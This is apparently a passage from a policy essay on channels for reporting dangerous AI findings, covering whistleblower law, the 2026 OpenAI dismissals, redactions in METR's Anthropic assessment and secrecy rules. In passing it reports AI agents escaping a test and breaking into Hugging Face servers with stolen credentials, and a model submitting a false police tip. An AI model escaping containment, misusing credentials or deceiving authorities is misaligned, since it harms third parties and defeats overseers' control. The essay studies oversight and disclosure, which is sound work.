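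Narrower reporting duties would also reduce the load. The Frontier Model Forum argues that very broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. However, a definition that requires deaths or injuries is too narrow. For hazardous capabilities, a better trigger would be a test result above a threshold that the developer and the recipient had agreed on beforehand. Each developer would then send few reports, and would send them before the harm occurred.

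A backlog is also a security problem, because hundreds of unread annexes would be a tempting target. An office should not accept an annex until someone is ready to read it.

### Developer first or government first?

When a hosted model has a weakness, the developer is usually the best party to receive the details first. The developer can reproduce the problem, change the model within days and check its records for signs that someone has already exploited the weakness. Telling the developer adds relatively little risk, because it already has the model.

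The developer may play down the finding or ignore it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a record of a known danger could later help someone sue the developer, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge the report. A developer also can't repair a competitor's model, prepare a vaccine or warn every hospital.

A government can do more of those things and may have secret information that helps it judge the claim, but it can also overreact. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows the weaknesses of reporting to either the developer or the government. Lawfare reports that Anthropic dismissed the concern, and Anthropic says the government then acted without giving specifics.

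The choice is less stark if the finder separates the claim from the details. When the developer can fix the weakness, the finder can send the developer the details and, on the same day, tell a government body that the weakness exists and the date by which it should be fixed. Officials then know whom to question if the deadline passes without a fix. They don't need the details unless the developer disputes the finding or fails to act.

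Under this arrangement, even a claim without details can leak, and officials who hear of a danger may feel obliged to act before the developer has had time to respond. It would help if the government agreed that it would normally wait for a short, fixed period before acting, with an exception for attacks already under way.

When the developer can't remove the danger, the government or another defender should get the details first. For example, the developer of an open-weight model can do little except withhold the next version, but a health agency can begin work on a countermeasure. Going to the government or another defender first also makes sense when the developer is the suspected wrongdoer or hasn't answered an earlier report. If an attack seems imminent, the finder should alert the authorities and the developer immediately and let each ask for the details it needs.

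Someone who has signed a developer's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to use any of these routes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for governments, which would remove that obstacle for members of bounty programmes if developers adopt it before a finder needs it.

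## Protecting the person who reports

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Before contacting a regulator, someone who finds a dangerous ability in a company's model needs to know whether such a law applies. In the United States, it often doesn't, and sometimes even a lawyer can't be sure.

### Why ordinary law fits badly

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a broken law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company whose own tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester tells the government. California, where most people who build the leading models work, has a strong general whistleblower statute, but it would not stop the company from firing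 the tester unless the release broke a law or regulation.

Federal law protects whistleblowers industry by industry, with specific protections for railway, aviation and nuclear workers but none for staff of AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI employees turned to securities law, arguing that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point out that by this reasoning, employees of a company that had made no safety commitments would have nothing to report under securities law, however dangerous its models were.

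Evidence such as a transcript or a test method may also be a trade secret. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect a tester whose employer has done nothing illegal. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the result of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the method is. If so, an employee who reports the claim without the details takes less legal risk and reveals less hazardous information.

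Contracts can silence people as well. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee can't count on that, and the threat of a lawsuit alone may keep them quiet.

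A law that protected every disclosure would be a mistake. LawAI warns that it could shield someone who published details that help others reproduce a dangerous ability. It could also let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who knows them.

### What the main laws and bills protect

| | California (SB 53) | New York (labour law) | European Union | Grassley bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
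| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they must believe | With reasonable cause, that there is a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Reasonably, that there is a broken law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | On reasonable grounds, that the information is true and shows a breach of EU law | Reasonably, that there is a violation, a security weakness or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
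| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Supervisors and public bodies | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, the employer |
| Hazardous attachments | No rule | No rule | An encrypted reporting tool, but no special rule | No rule |

California's law protects the fewest people. It does not cover an engineer who comes across a transcript while repairing a server, or a contractor hired to test a chatbot before release.

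This part of the law also sets the highest bar, since it covers only catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a model that can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippling critical infrastructure. An employee who reported that danger might not be protected here unless the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The employee also has to estimate the harm before reporting, when nobody knows how much the model would do.

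The protection is in one respect broader than the developer's duty to report incidents, which mostly begins after somebody has been hurt. An employee can report a catastrophic risk before it harms anyone, so the law may protect them for telling officials something the company had no duty to report.

New York protects workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues call the state the exception to a general rule that state laws protect only reports of violations, though LawAI notes that Illinois has a very similar standard. Workers in New York must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger.

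An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have added penalties of up to $10,000 for each employee a developer punished, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. In the enacted law, the section that contained this protection covers incident reports instead, so workers rely mainly on the general labour law.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the invitation is open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and covers unsafe practices as well as illegal ones. But the powers it describes all concern breaches of the law, including, from January 2027, breaches of the RAISE Act. The office might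 therefore receive a true warning about a lawful but dangerous model and have little power to act on it. James has since announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so someone knowledgeable could at least read such warnings.

The European Union also protects only reports of breaches, but its AI Act counts more conduct as a breach. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous test result may be illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that encrypts reports and lets staff exchange messages with people who stay anonymous. A tester in San Francisco can use the tool, but would struggle to enforce European protection against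 an American employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in American protections. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a worker would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. No contract could waive the protection. However, the sponsors' summary in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) refers to "failures to respond" to substantial dangers. The Act might therefore not protect a tester who alerts the government on the day of the discovery, before the company has had time to respond.

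The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues present the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, but the original bill covered them too, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. The protections were still a proposal on October 15. By then the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

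AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. European law already offers similar protection. For hazardous findings, the protection should cover a public statement that the danger exists and that officials ignored it, but not publication of the transcript.

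### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

All four sets of rules omit independent evaluators, who are very important recipients of disclosures about AI. A dispute at OpenAI shows how exposed this leaves people who talk to evaluators.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

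OpenAI told reporters its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, the company said on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust.

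The researchers' letter says that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different situation:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR. He said the company told him that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, and gave no further details. Talking to METR, he said, was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
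- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error by OpenAI had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the rule each person broke or, where it alleges a disclosure, the recipient, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the material was hazardous, commercially valuable or merely embarrassing.

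Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, see hypocrisy. They point out that on September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and that the company's president had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish a motive, and their commentary takes the side of whistleblowers, whom they help professionally. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may sincerely think a conversation is part of the job while company policy forbids sharing a particular document in it.

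The researchers fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues less willing to speak freely. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe. Cautious staff will then avoid some conversations that they would otherwise have had.

Even if the Grassley bill had been law, it would probably not have protected disclosures to METR. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not protect disclosures to watchdog groups, and METR is not a government body. An employee who talks to an evaluator depends on the employer's permission.

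### Who may approve a disclosure to an evaluator

A company that invites an evaluator has to decide who can approve sharing documents with them. If managers approve every document, they protect the company's secrets but also choose the evidence the evaluator will use to judge them. If the employee decides alone, information moves quickly, but a misjudgment can release a hazardous detail, and the employee may not learn that the company disagreed with the decision until a dismissal meeting.

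Balesni's account shows why careful redaction doesn't solve this. He says he removed the sensitive details, but the company might have had a different view of which details were sensitive. A written permission, agreed before the evaluation starts, could draw the line by type of information:

- The employee may always tell the evaluator that a result exists, when the test took place and who holds the record.
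- For transcripts, safeguard designs and trade secrets, the employee asks a named officer who does not work on the product. The officer answers within two working days.
- If the officer refuses, the evaluator gets the refusal in writing and may publish the fact that it happened.
- Before the company dismisses anyone over a disclosure to the evaluator, an outside reviewer checks whether the permission covered it.

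The company would still control its most sensitive material and could still dismiss someone who ignored the rules. It could no longer hide a result's existence from the evaluator, which is something an evaluation is meant to prevent. An evaluator could make such terms a condition of taking the job, although one that depends on the company for work may hesitate to insist.

### Borrowing from the intelligence agencies

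American intelligence employees have a stricter version of the same problem. Their evidence may be classified, and showing it to the wrong person can be a crime. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives them a route to Congress:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency and can inspect its records.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is a credible "urgent concern".
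3. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions for making contact securely.

An employee who needs legal advice can show classified material only to a lawyer who has a security clearance and the agency's permission to see it.

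Much of this would suit hazardous AI findings. The inspector general can open the files, so the employee doesn't have to copy them. The deadlines make it harder to ignore a complaint, and the direct route gives the employee an alternative if the inspector general rejects the complaint. An AI version would also need lawyers vetted in advance to read hazardous material. Otherwise an employee would have to choose between going without proper advice and showing a weapon recipe to an unvetted lawyer.

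The system's best-known failure came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department, which decided the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. He did not forward it within the seven days. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Congress demanded it, and the administration released it about two and a half weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

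So the official who must pass the complaint on can block it, and the president can remove the person meant to prevent that. The inspector general got around the obstruction by separating the claim from the details, as a finder can with a three-level report. A law on AI warnings could make this automatic by requiring the first recipient of a report to notify a second body of its existence the same day.

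Agency employees also generally can't take a claim of retaliation to court and must rely on internal reviews. Agencies control the clearances of both the employee and the lawyer, and could use them to punish someone. An AI company that appointed its own inspector general would have even more control, since it would pay that person's salary. The role belongs outside the company, in a government office or an independent body that developers can't defund.

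### Warning without taking the evidence

An employee may want to copy the evidence before anyone can delete it. If the file is hazardous, this puts instructions for making a weapon on a home computer or in a personal email account. Copying it may also break a contract or the law, and it gives the employer a reason for dismissal unrelated to the warning. EU law protects whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, but American workers have no such general protection.

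The safer course is to describe where the evidence is and let the recipient get it. A tester at the company that makes the invented Model M might write:

> I test models for safety. On 3 March, Model M gave serious help with one stage of making a biological weapon. The record is in the evaluation archive as run 212, and the head of testing has read it. On 9 March managers decided to release the model without a new filter. I have not copied the record. Please ask for it soon, because the company deletes test records after 90 days.

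An official who reads this knows what to request, from whom and by when, and although a thief could learn from it which model to try, it doesn't describe a method.

If the tester fears that the company will alter the record, the tester could send the official a cryptographic hash of the file, with its random string, which would expose any change. But the tester would have to compute the hash on the company's computer, which may log the calculation. Some employers would treat that as misconduct, so the tester should get legal advice first.

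This approach relies on a recipient with the power to demand the file. The EU's AI Office can request documents from a developer and test the model. An American attorney general can usually demand records when investigating a possible violation, but may not be able to if the company has broken no law. An employee who expects that difficulty can still keep a note of dates, names and decisions that leaves out the dangerous content.

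Another possibility is an escrow service, which holds a person's account until an agreed condition is met. Wilson and colleagues explain why this might help. After the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees came forward about safety. Each had seen hazards but did not know about the others, so the company could deal with their complaints separately. Psst, a non-profit that helped to publish the paper, runs a "digital safe" where workers can leave an encrypted account. Psst's lawyers look for others with the same concern.

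The drawback is that a match may never come. Suppose six people know about run 212, and each independently has a 30% chance of using the safe. The chance that at least two use it is about 58%, but there is a 30% chance that exactly one does, in which case the warning stays unread while the company releases the model. If the danger is urgent, the depositor should therefore set a date on which the lawyers will act even without a match. The account should contain only the claim and the location of the evidence.

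### What reporting costs, and whether anonymity helps

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists and spent 1.5 to 3 hours researching each. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because some records were unclear. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats.

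Half of the 30 people first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. People who get no response tend to tell someone else, who may be less careful with hazardous material, so a company that wants to keep warnings inside has a good reason to answer them.

These figures may not be representative, because the lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower got a result, and nearly three-quarters are American. They leave out people who were ignored and people who said nothing. Mistreatment can make a case famous, so the sample may exaggerate the rate of retaliation, but people whose reports failed may have fared even worse. Even if the sample were fair, with only 30 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. None of the cases comes from today's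 AI companies.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as American financial regulators do, with awards of 10% to 30%. That could work well when a company lies about its safety tests. But someone who reports a dangerous ability that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share. Rewards could also tempt people to collect more documents than a warning needs. A programme that covers hazardous findings should pay for information that leads officials to the evidence, and not pay extra for copies of documents.

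Beri and Baker also want offices to accept anonymous reports, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mostly because they chose famous cases and because the whistleblowers were under stress. Some people prefer to be named because it makes retaliation easier to spot.

Anonymity is harder to keep when a finding is hazardous, because few people will have seen it. If six people could open run 212, the company has six suspects. The tester's message also mentions the decision on 9 March, which narrows the list to two if only two of them knew about it. Removing the date would protect the tester better but make the claim harder to check.

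An expert who receives a report may also need to know how the testers prompted the model or whether anyone repeated the result, but can't ask the sender of an anonymous letter. A two-way mailbox like the AI Office's partly solves this, as long as the reporter keeps checking it from a device the employer doesn't control. A lawyer can also pass questions and answers between them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly suggests that a possible government-run AI project use a surrogate to argue an anonymous employee's case, in a channel that must resolve the concern as well as record it. The surrogate would need enough technical knowledge to answer follow-up questions, and might have to be a vetted reader.

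The recipient can also protect the reporter by making broad requests for records. If it asks the company for run 212, the company will know that somebody has talked. Asking several developers at once to let it inspect all their biology tests from the first quarter reveals much less. Officials should read the records on the companies' premises, so that the broader request doesn't bring more hazardous transcripts into a government office.

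## Keeping secrecy from burying the warning

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may withhold the details because they could help somebody do harm or because they make the company look careless. The company usually decides which details are hazardous, and outsiders who can't see the withheld details can't tell whether embarrassment influenced the decision. The public faced this problem with the OpenAI dismissals.

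A redaction is poor evidence that the missing passage was dangerous, because a company may also redact passages that are merely embarrassing. Suppose a company would remove 95% of its hazardous passages and 80% of its embarrassing ones. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, on seeing a redaction, raise the chance of a real hazard only from 50% to 54%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80). Asking for an explanation may not help, because the company can reply, sometimes truthfully, that the explanation would be hazardous too.

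In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more broadly against publishing verdicts without evidence. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, and that scientists outside the industry can't help set standards if they can't see the evidence the standards should rest on. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge whether an evaluator investigated thoroughly or went easy on the company, which they can't tell from the conclusion alone.

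Cotra writes about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and most evidence about that risk contains no weapon instructions. She also accepts that trade secrets will force some redactions. Her argument leaves room to withhold a transcript about a pathogen, but it is a reason not to extend the same secrecy to everything else a company would like to keep quiet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

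From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided test results from unreleased models, measurements taken during training, and meetings with staff who helped METR interpret the data (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

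Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

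The published evidence is compatible with a much wider range. In METR's main analysis, a score that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR's judgment also rested on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described its aim as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR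 could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is one of the missing pieces. This is a serious loss because the absence of bottlenecks is probably the most alarming thing METR found.

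A reader of the published version can conclude that evaluators with unusual access believe the speed-up is real and large, and that the public benchmarks don't establish how large. There are some reasons to trust those evaluators. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly. In its review of a risk report from February 2026, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already thought.

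The same reader can't check whether the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2 or near 1.4. They also can't tell whether another expert would agree that AI caused most of the change. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

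Anthropic's reason for the redactions doesn't distinguish danger from competition. A reckless developer could use faster research methods to build a powerful model sooner, which is a real hazard, but any competitor would also value them highly. Three weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had treated these as different grounds for withholding information. It said some information could be useful to malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, was commercially sensitive.

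Asking on behalf of readers who don't build AI is a good way to find out which ground for redaction matters. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) gives one explanation for all the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

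Byrne (2026) answered that day in a reply of the same title. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but said a committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne has the better argument. MPs don't train AI models, so Anthropic's reason supports strict conditions on how they read the report more than a refusal. A copy in Parliament could leak, and a rival would need only one leak. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report at its London office without taking copies.

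Anthropic has also left out information that had no obvious value to anyone except the public. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

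Admitting that the figure might exceed 2 could not have taught a competitor how to train a model. Anthropic let METR publish its criticism, although it had the right to redact private information from that review too. But the public still learned about the uncertainty nearly three months late.

### Late disclosure

A hazard justifies delaying publication only if waiting will make it safer, for example because a company is replacing a filter or users are installing a patch. Delays often have other causes.

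When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some details were probably hazardous for a time, because another intruder could have used the stolen credentials or the same route in until Hugging Face blocked them. Such repairs usually take days. METR's detailed account appeared on August 26, and an investigation of that size could easily take several weeks. The need to investigate is a good reason to publish a full report late, but it doesn't justify delaying the first warning to others who might be vulnerable.

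Officials were also unclear about what the rules required. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated September 4, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the British AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Without a rule, developers decide when to report them.

METR could be much more open about its evidence in the report on the break-in, a real cyberattack, than in the one on the pace of Anthropic's research. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the break-in report about as well as she can, although METR withheld its prompts and code. Two reports on two companies are a small sample, but they suggest that the commercial value of information can restrict a report more than its danger does.

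Anthropic's most criticised delay involved an incident with no hazardous details. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports the police's complaint that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, but it could have wasted an investigator's time. Nobody could have learned to do anything dangerous from hearing about it, so Anthropic had no safety reason to wait once it knew. The remedy for the delay in detection is closer monitoring, such as a rule that staff check the logs of every test with internet access within a week.

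In a third, more mixed case, Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. If staff had noticed the gap while it was open, they would have been right to keep it from the public until they had closed it, because announcing it would have invited people to exploit it. But the risk of exploitation does not excuse Anthropic's failure to notice the gap for months.

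A company could make these causes visible by recording four dates for each incident: when it happened, when staff noticed it, when it became safe to publish, and when the company told people. Only the time between the second and third dates is delay for the sake of safety.

### Secrets that rarely end

The United States has handled sealed disclosures from private citizens for decades. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Inventors who disobey can lose their rights to the invention and go to prison for up to two years, even if they have never worked for the government.

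A secrecy order lasts for one year, but the patent office renews it whenever the agency states that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can ask for the order to be lifted, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Just under 5,800 orders were in force at the end of September 2017, according to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, and the total has been around 6,000 in more recent years. In the year to September 2017, the office issued about 130 new orders and lifted fewer than 30, or roughly one in 200 of those in force. At that rate, which has been higher in some other years, half of the orders would still be in force after about 140 years.

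The orders may be justified despite these numbers. Many cover military technology that the government paid for, and the inventors may not want to publish. But an official who renews an order takes no risk, while one who lifts it may be blamed if an enemy uses the invention, so an annual review can easily become a formality.

Publicity has sometimes worked faster. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months. An inventor who quietly obeyed could not have put the same pressure on the government.

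The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about their design is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. No official has to judge that a particular idea is dangerous, so there is no order for anyone to count or renew. The Department of Energy has declassified many topics and publishes a list of those decisions, but the automatic declassification that applies to most old American secrets doesn't cover the rest.

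The government used this rule against *The Progressive* in 1979, when a court stopped the magazine from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb. About six months later a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. The court had sealed much of the evidence, and the magazine's lawyers could not discuss some of it with their clients.

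An AI company could create a similar system unintentionally. Sealing every transcript from a biology test is sensible on the day of the test, because nobody has read them all yet. But if the company never reviews them, the harmless and embarrassing transcripts stay secret along with the dangerous ones.

### Making redactions answerable

If a company has to give a written reason for each redaction, it can't use one respectable phrase to cover everything. American agencies already mark which exemption they are relying on when they redact documents released under freedom-of-information law, and a court can demand an itemised list. An AI company could use short labels such as "weapon detail", "unrepaired flaw" and "trade secret", and put the full explanation in the sealed annex. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to redact, but readers should know if it accounts for most of the gaps.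 Writing the reasons takes staff time, and putting "unrepaired flaw" beside a paragraph about a named filter would show an attacker where to look, so the company may have to give some labels only as totals for a whole chapter.

A dishonest company can still apply the wrong label, so someone independent has to compare the labels with the full text. Evaluators don't always do this. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR said it had not assessed whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence. By contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text and discussed the redactions planned for the public version.

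A reviewer who sees everything can also catch omissions, which leave no visible gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". But adding a reviewer means one more person who could leak, some delay, and a fee that someone other than the developer should pay. Reviewers may also disagree, as the NSABB did in its divided vote. In a tie, a sensible rule would be to withhold weapon details but publish statements about the size of the risk.

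METR's agreement with Anthropic already gave METR the right to say when redactions had changed what the evidence suggested. This stops a company from removing inconvenient evidence and then presenting what remains as an independent endorsement. The right is useful because METR's statements about redactions vary from report to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. A reader who compares these statements can see that the November redactions were unusually damaging.

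An evaluator could also say whether someone who saw only the public evidence would probably rate the risk higher or lower than the evaluator does. That would add only one word, but a competitor might learn something even from that word. An evaluator may also hesitate to use its right if it fears that the company will refuse access next time. A law could protect the right better than a private agreement.

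### Ending secrecy, and ending silence

An expiry date prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect, but it achieves little if renewal is automatic, as patent secrecy orders show. If a reviewer instead had to make a fresh case for each redaction every year and succeeded 90% of the time, only about 35% (0.9^10) of the redactions would remain after ten years. This would take a lot of work, and it would be reckless to publish a weapon method because an official missed a deadline. For such methods, the expiry date should trigger a review by someone new. Trade secrets and risk assessments can safely become public automatically. Restrictions on evidence about the speed of AI research should expire within months, because evidence released several model generations later would come too late to serve as a warning.

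An appeal addresses a different abuse, in which only the company that made a bad decision can correct it. Byrne has so far had to appeal to Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would take the decision away from the company but is a slow and political remedy for a single redaction. A small standing panel, with members already cleared to read hazardous material, could decide within a few weeks. It would need to limit who may appeal, or competitors would use appeals to seek out secrets. Each member would also be another person who knows the details, so the panel should see only the disputed passage.

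Published counts can reveal neglect that no single case would show. Outsiders would not know that the government rarely lifts patent secrecy orders if nobody published the totals. A clearinghouse for AI warnings could report each year how many it received and confirmed, how many led to a fix, how many got no answer, and the typical wait. Recipients might then close easy cases quickly to improve their figures. Small numbers can also give information away, because readers can match a single warning with a developer's announcement of a new filter. Annual totals, or ranges such as "one to five", would reduce that risk but make the figures less informative.

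A warning needs a deadline after which it goes to another recipient if nobody responds. The statutory deadlines in California and New York cover how quickly developers must report, but not whether officials respond. Suppose each of three recipients independently has a 30% chance of ignoring a warning. A warning sent to only one of them would fail 30% of the time. If it goes to the next recipient whenever one doesn't respond, it fails only when all three ignore it, which happens 2.7% of the time. With 14 days for each recipient, the third would get it on day 28, which is far too slow for an imminent attack but tolerable for many other dangers.

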